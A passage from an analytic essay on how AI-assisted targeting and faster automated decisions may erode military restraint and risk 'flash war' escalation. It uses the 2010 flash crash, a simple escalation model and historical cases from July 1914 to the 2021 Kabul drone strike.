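Other states may say little about the loss of the old restraint, because it was never a legal duty. A government that protests against 17,000 lawful strikes can't cite a broken rule, as it could if a hospital were bombed. It has to argue that lawful force can be excessive in total, and it may not want to hold its own army to that standard. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the campaign group Article 36, raises the concern that permissive international discussions will help to validate a slide towards more automated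 violence. It describes the pattern so far as an increased volume of attacks "with scant human evaluation", and calls on states to stop using AI to generate targets.

The practice of states has weakened norms of war before. Bode and Huelss (2017) mention the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War. A 1936 agreement generally required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but both sides sank ships without warning. The rule remained in force, and in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it, but the tribunal based no part of his sentence on the breach, citing British and American conduct.

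An unwritten habit of restraint should be easier to lose than that rule, because abandoning it breaks no law. However, the submarine case happened in a war in which the main powers were fighting for survival, so it does not show that a new technology can weaken a norm when less is at stake.

Norms can also loosen because lawyers argue for looser ones. Modirzadeh (2025) examines "LSCO lawyering", the legal arguments of American military lawyers preparing for large-scale combat operations, such as a war with China. Modirzadeh responds to several objections, including that these lawyers are making only a modest call for fidelity to the law and that they could not change international humanitarian law in this way even if they tried. An army that expects a major war may therefore loosen its rules even without targeting software.

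Belligerents still face some pressure to show restraint. An essay from the American Academy in Berlin argues that even weakened humanitarian law has made wars more humane, because belligerents know they may face international consequences for ignoring it. Some of that pressure probably applies to lawful attacks too, because foreign governments and voters who see pictures of a ruined district rarely know which strikes were proportionate.

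### Whether a shortage of targets was the real limit

Shereshevsky says the argument about restraint rests on theoretical analysis, not empirical findings. Shereshevsky and two colleagues did run an experiment, but it addressed a separate question, whether people defer to targeting software. For now, then, we can judge the theory only by how plausible its assumptions are.

One objection is that, long before AI, armies had far more destructive power than they used. The United States could have destroyed Hanoi with nuclear weapons during the Vietnam War and did not, so a lack of capacity cannot explain its restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky have a reasonable answer, because their argument concerns the capacity to find lawful targets. An army that flattens a city can hardly claim to have obeyed the law, but an army with a list of 18,000 separate military objectives may be able to defend every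 strike as lawful.

More targets lead to more strikes only if the army has more weapons than targets. Suppose an air force uses one bomb per target and can drop 60 bombs a day, but finds only 20 lawful targets a day. Software that finds 50 would allow 30 more strikes a day. If the air force could drop only 15 bombs a day, the software would add no strikes. The effect of AI on restraint may therefore differ between two armies that buy the same system. It may also change during a war, for instance when an ally sends more bombs or a factory starts producing cheap drones.

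Political aims can lower the limit further. A government that wants a ceasefire within days, or hopes to govern the territory afterwards, has reasons not to strike most of the targets on its list. Shereshevsky accepts that the danger depends on such factors, and considers it greatest where hostility between the parties weakens moral and practical restraint and gives them an incentive to hit as many targets as possible. This makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because extreme hostility can cause great destruction by itself. Shany and Shereshevsky list vengeance, loose legal interpretations and the presence of fighters among civilians, alongside the software, as possible causes of the high death toll in Gaza.

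A faster campaign might also end sooner. An army that strikes 50 targets a day reaches 100 in two days, while a slower army might take a year. If the enemy gives up at that point, the faster army has done no more damage from the air than the slower one would have, and it may have spared civilians months of hunger, displacement and ground fighting. But this benefit depends on the enemy giving up, and the army stopping, at about that point. After a month at the same rate, the faster army would have struck 1,500 targets, as many as the slower army would reach in 15 years. An enemy that has lost its headquarters and communications may also struggle to agree to a surrender or to make its own troops obey one.

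The hardest objection to answer is that an army without AI might destroy as much by other means. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) compares the recent American tempo in Iran with the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq in 2003, which reportedly killed an average of 300 civilians a day. Commanders in 2003 had nothing like today's decision-support systems, but they had a large staff and months to prepare. The comparison therefore shows that an army can reach a very high tempo without AI, at least at the start of a war it has planned, but not that it could keep finding new targets at that rate once it had used up its prepared list.

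Shereshevsky treats it as a major open question how much destruction states would cause without decision-support systems in intense urban wars between bitter enemies. They might cause much less, or they might still attack as widely as human capacity allowed. Worse still, a government determined to keep bombing but short of verified targets could accept weaker evidence that a building is military, or shell a whole district because fighters are somewhere in it. A long list of individually checked targets would be better for civilians than either practice, even if the army struck all of them.

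## Fast automated exchanges and the flash-crash analogy

If opposing armies both use AI to make decisions faster, their systems could react to each other within seconds and escalate the fighting before anyone in either government had decided to. Writers who fear this often compare it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes in markets where computer programs did much of the trading.

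### What happened on 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published a joint staff report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account and analyses trading records from the market where the crash began.

Traders in that market buy and sell the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

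High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It would aim to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 did, even if traders had only passed the same contracts around. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the regulators' report, attributes the crash to this loop.

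The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By the end, buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The fall was fastest in its last part. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the fund that regulators had singled out made only sales between 2:32 and 2:51, so it kept selling for more than five minutes after the price had turned. The big order alone therefore cannot explain the fall, because it pushed the price down while buyers were missing and the price recovered once they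 came back.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 deals at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled these deals after the market closed.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the best price, these traders take them before slower traders can, and the price moves. On a calm day this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May the high-frequency traders were also selling their own holdings, so they took the last offers to buy when other sellers most needed them.

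### How a trading pause works

Many investors place stop-loss orders, which are orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One fall can trigger a batch of these sales, which can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The Chicago exchange's "stop logic" pauses trading to interrupt this chain. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that the pause lets new orders arrive that the exchange can match with the waiting stop-loss orders.

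According to the published version of *The Flash Crash*, traders can submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completes no trades. It then holds an auction to set a starting price, as it does each morning, before normal trading resumes. The five-second pause gives a person little time to think, but it is very long for a trading program, and it puts everyone who wants to buy into the same auction.

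Other circuit breakers last longer. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and American markets added breakers for individual shares after 2010. In each case the market's operators can stop all its traders at once, including those who would rather continue.

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash because battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether military systems might interact so quickly that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. Armies have a reason to take this risk, because each may fear that a slower system will lose to a faster one.

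*Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes two ways automated systems could escalate a conflict. In one, the systems on both sides respond to each other. A system built to win battles may recommend hitting harder because that is the best move whatever the enemy does. If the enemy's system does the same, both sides end up in a bigger war that neither wanted. Similarly, investors who sell in a falling market to avoid losses collectively deepen the fall.

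The other way involves a human commander. Software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. The commander has minutes to choose and no time to check the report, so he or she may just accept whatever the software suggests. Brown, Gould and Hamilton conclude that human approval might only delay escalation. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, used a similar idea in a fictional war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

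Brown, Gould and Hamilton call high-frequency trading the primary driver of the 2010 crash, a larger role than Kirilenko and colleagues found. The crash began with a large order that people had set up badly, when traders were already nervous. It is good evidence that fast systems can greatly amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they would start a war between two countries otherwise at peace.

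### A simple model of escalation

A small model, which is only an illustration, separates the effect of speed from the effect of how each side responds. Suppose two armies exchange fire, and each exchange multiplies the amount of force by *g*. One exchange takes time *c*, and people can intervene only after time *T*. By then, force has grown by

growth = *g*^(*T*/*c*)

An artillery battery ordered to answer every five shells with six has a *g* of 1.2, and one ordered to answer every five with four has a *g* of 0.8. The table assumes that both armies follow the same rule and that nobody can intervene for 60 minutes.

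| Length of one exchange | Exchanges in 60 minutes | Force after 60 minutes, *g* = 1.2 | Force after 60 minutes, *g* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.44 times | 0.64 times |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 3.0 times | 0.26 times |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 8.9 times | 0.07 times |
| 1 minute | 60 | about 56,000 times | almost zero |

With *g* above 1, shortening each exchange from half an hour to one minute turns a modest increase into an absurdly large one. With *g* below 1, the same change calms the exchange sooner. Speed therefore amplifies whichever trend the response rule produces, whether escalation or calming. An army worried about a flash war should examine its standing orders for returning fire at least as closely as its computers.

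The effect of speed depends on the ratio of *T* to *c*. If people or an automatic safeguard could step in after two minutes, one-minute exchanges would again produce growth of only 1.44. The Chicago exchange's pause worked this way because a program that monitored the market could act as fast as the programs trading in it. But intervention helps only if it lowers *g*. Brown, Gould and Hamilton point out that human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling parts of their portfolios as prices fell.

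The model treats *g* and *c* as independent, but they may not be. A hurried officer might choose a larger response than a calm one, which would raise *g* as *c* falls. Better sensors might instead reveal that the first shell was a stray, which would end the exchange. Calculation alone cannot show which effect is stronger, though simulated crises can give some idea.

No army could reach 56,000 times its opening fire, because it would run out of ammunition. Suppose a side has 1,000 missiles, opens with ten, and makes each volley 20 per cent larger than the last. It runs out on the seventeenth volley, which comes eight hours after the first if volleys are half an hour apart, or 16 minutes after if they are one minute apart. The limited stock limits the violence in both cases, but in the faster exchange the missiles run out before most governments could hold a meeting.

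Weapons also take time to arrive. If a half-hour exchange consists of 25 minutes of deciding and five minutes of flight, and software cuts the deciding to one minute, the exchange still takes six minutes. Force then grows about sixfold in an hour. Flight time slows the exchange only if each side waits for the missiles to land. An army that fires as soon as it detects a launch removes that delay, but also loses the chance to see what the missiles were aimed at.

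### How far the comparison holds

The lack of a common operator is the strongest reason to think that a military exchange could be harder to stop than a crash. The Chicago exchange could halt trading without the traders' consent. Two armies at war have no one above them who can halt both, and an army that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits. Market operators also know when to act because everyone can see the price. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest an "escalation metric" that would combine factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. They acknowledge that an aggressor might stay below the metric's threshold while taking what it wanted. The two sides would also have to agree on the figures when each had reasons to hide its own.

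Markets can also undo mistakes in a way that armies cannot. The exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 6 May, and most prices were nearly back to normal by 3:08 p.m. A share that has fallen too far attracts bargain hunters, whose buying tends to push the price back up. The deaths from a mistaken strike on a barracks are permanent, and they may give a government a reason to fight on even after it learns that the first shot was an accident.

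Other differences make a flash war less likely. Traders can sell the same contract back and forth repeatedly, but an army can fire each missile only once. Moving a brigade takes days, however quickly software recommends it. A skirmish usually becomes a wider war only if someone sends more forces, which gives political leaders time to refuse. The flash-war argument is therefore more convincing for the first minutes of a clash than for the weeks after it.

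The Cold War offers a little evidence on whether slow decisions help prevent escalation. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They credit this partly to decisions that took hours rather than seconds, and also to channels of communication, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and the superpowers' loose control over their proxies, which left room to back away. They doubt that these restraints will work as well in conflicts fought with AI.

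Because all four brakes were present together, we cannot tell from the record how much slowness contributed. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk that a proxy war becomes a war between great powers, but they think the increase may be small, partly because AI could also improve early warning and crisis management.

### Cyber operations, air defence and drone swarms

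The analogy should fit best where most of the time goes to making decisions rather than moving weapons. Cyber operations are the closest match, since attack software travels almost instantly and an attacker can copy it without using up a stock. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only in areas faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might have to reconsider if an authoritarian rival was willing to delegate more. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes these remarks as a sign of where competition over speed could lead.

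Each reply in a fast cyber exchange still needs a target. Finding out who launched an attack can take weeks, and getting into a well-defended network can take longer. A program that automatically strikes back at the apparent source might hit a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked. The greatest danger may be that an automated counter-attack reaches systems that support nuclear command, and the other side mistakes it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

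Air defences such as the Patriot can already fire by themselves because, as Altmann and Sauer note, people are sometimes too slow to stop an incoming missile or mortar shell. This need not create feedback. Shooting down a shell gives the enemy no new damage to avenge, so *g* may be well below 1. The danger grows when the weapon automatically fires back at the launch site, or when the target is a crewed aircraft.

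Two swarms of armed drones could react to each other more like trading programs do. In October 2016 the US Defense Department demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. The test involved only one swarm, so it shows that drones can coordinate, but not how they would behave against an opponent that adapts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that systems that pass their tests individually could still produce catastrophic results when they interact. Testing a swarm against another from the same military would help, but the enemy's software would still be unknown. A fight between swarms would end when the drones or their batteries ran out, unless someone sent more.

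Altmann and Sauer mention the risk of "high-tempo fratricide", in which autonomous weapons attack their own side faster than anyone can stop them. Even a general who cares little about escalation will want to avoid this, and may keep people in the chain of decisions as a safeguard.

In a flash war, two automated forces would respond to each other and escalate the violence too quickly for people to intervene. An air-defence battery shooting down a friendly aircraft would not qualify, because only one side's machines are involved. Writers who warn of flash wars rely on hypothetical cases rather than documented ones. Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe imagined attacks, Price and colleagues wrote fiction, and Grey and Segerie ask readers to picture automated retaliation with missiles in place of stocks. Because governments keep most cyber operations secret, a brief exchange of this kind could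 have happened without the public knowing.

### The pressure to strike first

Speed could also cause escalation before any exchange begins. Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side feels pushed to attack first when both would prefer to avoid war. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Under that definition, weapons are destabilising if they add significant incentives to launch a nuclear attack in a crisis, especially before leaders have had time to collect reliable information and weigh their options.

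In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that faster conventional war might make a government fear losing so quickly that it would have no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. To guard against this, it might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders advance permission to fire. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* reports an earlier version of Horowitz's warning, that fear of a quicker defeat could lead nuclear states to automate a first strike.

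The strength of this pressure depends on how many of a country's weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and an enemy's first strike could destroy 90. A leader who waits may be left with ten, so has a reason to fire at the first alarm. If 80 of the missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, the leader can wait and check whether the alarm is real. Horowitz therefore expects states that trust their ability to strike back to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

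AI might weaken that trust by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts it will do so soon. An attacker would have to follow many launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. Watching the oceans would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries, as well as better software.

Horowitz gives several other reasons the danger may be exaggerated. Leaders like to keep control over nuclear weapons, and armed forces want systems that work, so both have reason not to automate a launch. War plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. Faster detection of a launch could also give leaders more time to think. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would calmly let a machine decide whether to launch, but they are less reassuring if the government believes it is about to lose its leadership and its missiles.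 Horowitz also accepts that conventional fighting could directly threaten nuclear forces where both use the same command systems.

Horowitz says there is not yet empirical evidence to settle which side is right, and suggests that both could be right at different times. People may trust a new technology too much and miss its errors, then later trust it too little, even after it has improved. On this view, the risk would be greatest while armed forces are still learning what their systems cannot do.

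Horowitz adds that perceptions of speed matter more here than actual speed. A government might adopt a launch-on-warning policy because it wrongly believed that its enemy could win in an hour. The enemy would be no safer for having kept its systems slow unless it could convince the government that they were slow.

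## Earlier technologies that sped up military decisions

Nobody has documented a flash war, but governments and officers have had to adjust to faster machines since the nineteenth century. Five episodes between 1914 and 2021 are documented well enough to compare on four questions: how much time the technology saved or took away, what people did with that time, whether they held back, and what besides speed could explain the result. In July 1914 and in the false missile alarms of 1979 to 1983, the danger was escalation. In the other three, American crews killed civilians whom they mistook for enemies or failed to see.

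### Railways and telegrams in July 1914

The telegraph cut the time a government needed to reach a distant embassy from weeks or months to less than a day. In *Under the Wire*, a history of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy, Nickles argues that the faster pace invited more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often made short crises more warlike. Railways moved whole armies to a frontier in weeks. In *War by Timetable*, Taylor (1969) famously concluded that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, no army could risk starting its trains late, so politicians lost control of events to the military plans.

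The July Crisis of 1914 moved slowly in its first weeks. A Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia but did not deliver its ultimatum until 23 July, 25 days later. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, reports that the note was essentially ready by 12 July. The encyclopedia entry *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online) explains that Vienna delayed on purpose, because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest and because the French president was about to visit Russia, where the two allies could have agreed on a response in person. The ultimatum gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that ministers in Vienna had designed to be refused.

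Steury (2004), in a review titled *Under the Wire*, concludes that speed "certainly was not the issue" in 1914. The Serbian deadline was a pure case of induced time pressure, because Vienna took more than three weeks to act and left everyone else two days to respond.

Speed mattered more in the last week of the July 1914 crisis. Germany planned to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army. Russia had fewer railway lines to its western border and needed a month or more to concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014). Germany could wait only as long as Russia did nothing. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret preparations to shorten its mobilisation, and the Germans found out. By 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was warning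 that the military situation was worsening daily. The generals hurried because they feared losing the head start that Russia's slowness had given Germany.

Attempts at a diplomatic settlement came too late. At three in the morning on 30 July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered to support any reasonable German proposal, and to leave France and Russia to the consequences if they refused it. The German government had probably heard about the Russian mobilisation before Grey's telegram was drafted.

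Historians still disagree about how much those lost days mattered. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg calls it "largely correct" that Russia's mobilisation cut short talks that would normally have produced an agreement. But he adds that military preparations had also prompted the talks, since governments became interested in a settlement only once they believed war was close. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, which would make the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction. 1914-1918-online also stresses leaders' choices, finding that those in Vienna and Berlin mostly did not want a European war but were willing to risk one.

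Governments still had some choice after the trains were moving. Ham's *War by train timetable* describes the trains as difficult, though not technically impossible, to stop. If Copeland is right, slower railways would have postponed the war without preventing it. On Trachtenberg's account, another week might have been enough to prevent it, but the governments had already had three weeks and used them for other things. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, makes a more modest claim that fits both views, which is that railways did not lead directly to war but quickened the competition between states that preceded it.

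### False missile alarms, 1979 to 1983

In missile warning, faster technology gave people more time. By the early 1960s American radars could give about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Detection and assessment would have taken much of that time, leaving the president only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

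Weapons also became faster to launch, as the US Air Force sought missiles like the Minuteman that it could fire within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). A president with such missiles can wait longer for confirmation of an attack, but can also launch on warning, which adds to the danger Horowitz describes from false alarms.

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Jimmy Carter. Officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and established in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The satellites and radars were working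 normally and had detected nothing. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

The satellites had added at least 10 minutes of warning and the check took less than six, so verification used only part of the time gained. Amoroso and colleagues fear that with AI it might use all of it. The check was quick because officers could compare the suspect display with independent sensors. They would have had much less time if the threat had come only from submarines near the coast, because an older radar network gave just three to seven minutes' warning of those missiles.

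A different fault caused two alarms in June 1980. A failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s in messages about the number of missiles launched. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives rare figures for how often people were called together to assess a signal.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
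| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

Duty officers handled the first two kinds of conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In 18 months, officers discussed 147 possible threats, of which four led to a threat assessment conference and none to a missile attack conference.

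One of those four involved real missiles, which the Soviet Union launched from submarines in a training exercise in March 1980. The projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Fast tracking data ended the alarm. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), William Odom, a military aide at the White House, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

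On 3 June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines shortly after the first false signal of an attack, because their duty officer had orders to alert them upon any indication of one. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, later told the duty officer to check the signal against data straight from the sensors before alerting crews in most conditions, accepting a small delay in exchange for fewer false starts. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by government auditors at the GAO.

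How close these false alarms came to causing war is disputed. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, said that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation and was a minute away from calling the president when the aide reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but the hour better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at about 2:26 a.m. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details deserve some caution.

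The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its new satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the satellites were meant to give leaders a few more minutes to decide. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. He judged it false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have used far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars detected nothing unusual.

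The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests another explanation for restraint in 1979, that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations at the time as already difficult. In any case, low tension cannot explain what Petrov did, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

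However, the implausible number of missiles made Petrov's decision easier, and the American officers had working sensors to consult. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He criticises defence officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the command system had design problems. These cases show that people can use a few minutes well when they have independent information and permission to doubt, but they are much weaker evidence of what people would do without either.

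### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles against them. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

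Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, treats it as a case of automation bias, in which Aegis marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter and the crew trusted the symbol despite evidence against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

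The Navy's findings support Kahn and colleagues on the main point. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The fighter label seems to have come from an operator who picked up a military signal from a different aircraft and attached it to this one. If so, a person put the wrong information on the screen, and the crew then believed it over correct measurements from the same system.

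An attacking fighter would have been within range in minutes whatever computers the ship had, so Aegis did not create the deadline. But the captain had added to the pressure by pursuing Iranian boats into Iranian waters, where the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with them. American captains in the Gulf also had a recent reason to fear waiting, because in May 1987 Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on USS *Stark*, which had not fired in its own defence.

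The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was watching the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat. He had about as much time, so a lack of time can't fully explain the shootdown. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and interpreted what they heard to fit. More time would have helped them only if someone had used it to check the altitude again.

### Fleeting targets in Iraq and Syria

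During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force counted 156 time-sensitive targets, such as leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 other dynamic targets. Fifty of the strikes were aimed at Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch later investigated and reported that none had killed its intended target. On 7 April, an American bomber hit a residential district of Baghdad about 45 minutes after a tip that Saddam Hussein was there. The bombs killed an estimated 18 civilians, and Saddam survived. Striking this quickly required a large staff. Kahn and colleagues estimate that more than two thousand people supported time-critical targeting, compared with 20 in a later unit that used AI.

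Human Rights Watch found that planned strikes on fixed targets in the same war had apparently caused few civilian casualties. Haste alone may not explain the difference, because the leaders were hiding among civilians and American forces located some of them by satellite phone signals that were accurate only to within about 100 metres. Another hour of legal review would not have shown which house in that area was the right one, but it might have persuaded a commander not to bomb any of them.

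The air campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, made hurried strikes routine. Khan (2021), a New York Times investigation, drew on 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties and visits to more than 100 strike sites. Most strikes in the campaign were dynamic, meaning that forces found and hit the target within minutes or hours. Planned strikes went through several working groups and often followed weeks or months of filming, but they became rarer over time. For dynamic strikes, staff might replace a full computer estimate of civilian casualties with a quick judgement from a video feed.

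Some of that video lasted only seconds. In January 2017, a crew over East Mosul attacked a building it had assessed as an Islamic State position. Three families were sheltering inside. After the building collapsed, someone typed near the end of the crew's chat log that there seemed to be children as well.

The US military counted 1,417 civilians killed by its campaign in Iraq and Syria, but Khan found hundreds of deaths it had missed. In more than half of the 216 cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. A longer review before firing would not have saved them, though a wider camera view or a second drone might have.

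Khan also found that planned strikes frequently killed civilians. The figures do not show which kind of strike killed more civilians on average, because they do not divide the strikes and deaths between planned and dynamic. If, for example, 90 per cent of strikes had been dynamic and had caused 80 per cent of the deaths, dynamic strikes would have killed four times as many people as planned ones in total, but less than half as many per strike.

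During the campaign, commanders also gave lower-ranking officers authority to approve strikes, fighting moved into crowded cities, and surveillance aircraft were in short supply. In one strike in Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the approving officer was saving more precise weapons for other imminent strikes. The officer may have had enough time to decide well, but the pace of the campaign still affected the choice because it used up the more precise weapons.

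### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The strike looks at first like a clear case of haste. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. They believed a white car was carrying explosives, but its driver worked for an American aid organisation.

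Drones had followed the car for about eight hours, far longer than the few minutes available to the captain of the *Vincennes*. The commander later said his forces lacked the time to develop a pattern of life, and they did not have weeks of footage showing how the driver usually spent his day. But an Air Force review blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new information to fit existing beliefs. The analysts saw ordinary stops and the loading of containers as preparations for an attack.

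The review also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but the people watching live missed the child. They expected a bomber, while the reviewers knew what to look for and could replay the video, so it is hard to say how many crews would have noticed. Two minutes would still have been enough to delay the launch if one person had seen the child and spoken up.

In this case, more surveillance gave analysts more material to misread. A separate team assigned to argue that the driver was innocent might have helped more than another eight hours of video. But if the car had carried a bomb, the delay from a long argument could have led to deaths at the airport. The commander could not know that the threat was false, and a real threat would have imposed the same deadline.

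### Faster communication and better estimates

Slow communication was itself dangerous in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it began working that August. The "hotline" sped up delivery, but it was a teletype rather than a telephone, so each side still had time to think before replying. Written messages were also easier to translate accurately.

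The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first major use during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have seen the flights as the start of an American intervention. But neither superpower wanted to fight in that war, so the Soviet government might have held back even if its officers had misread the flights.

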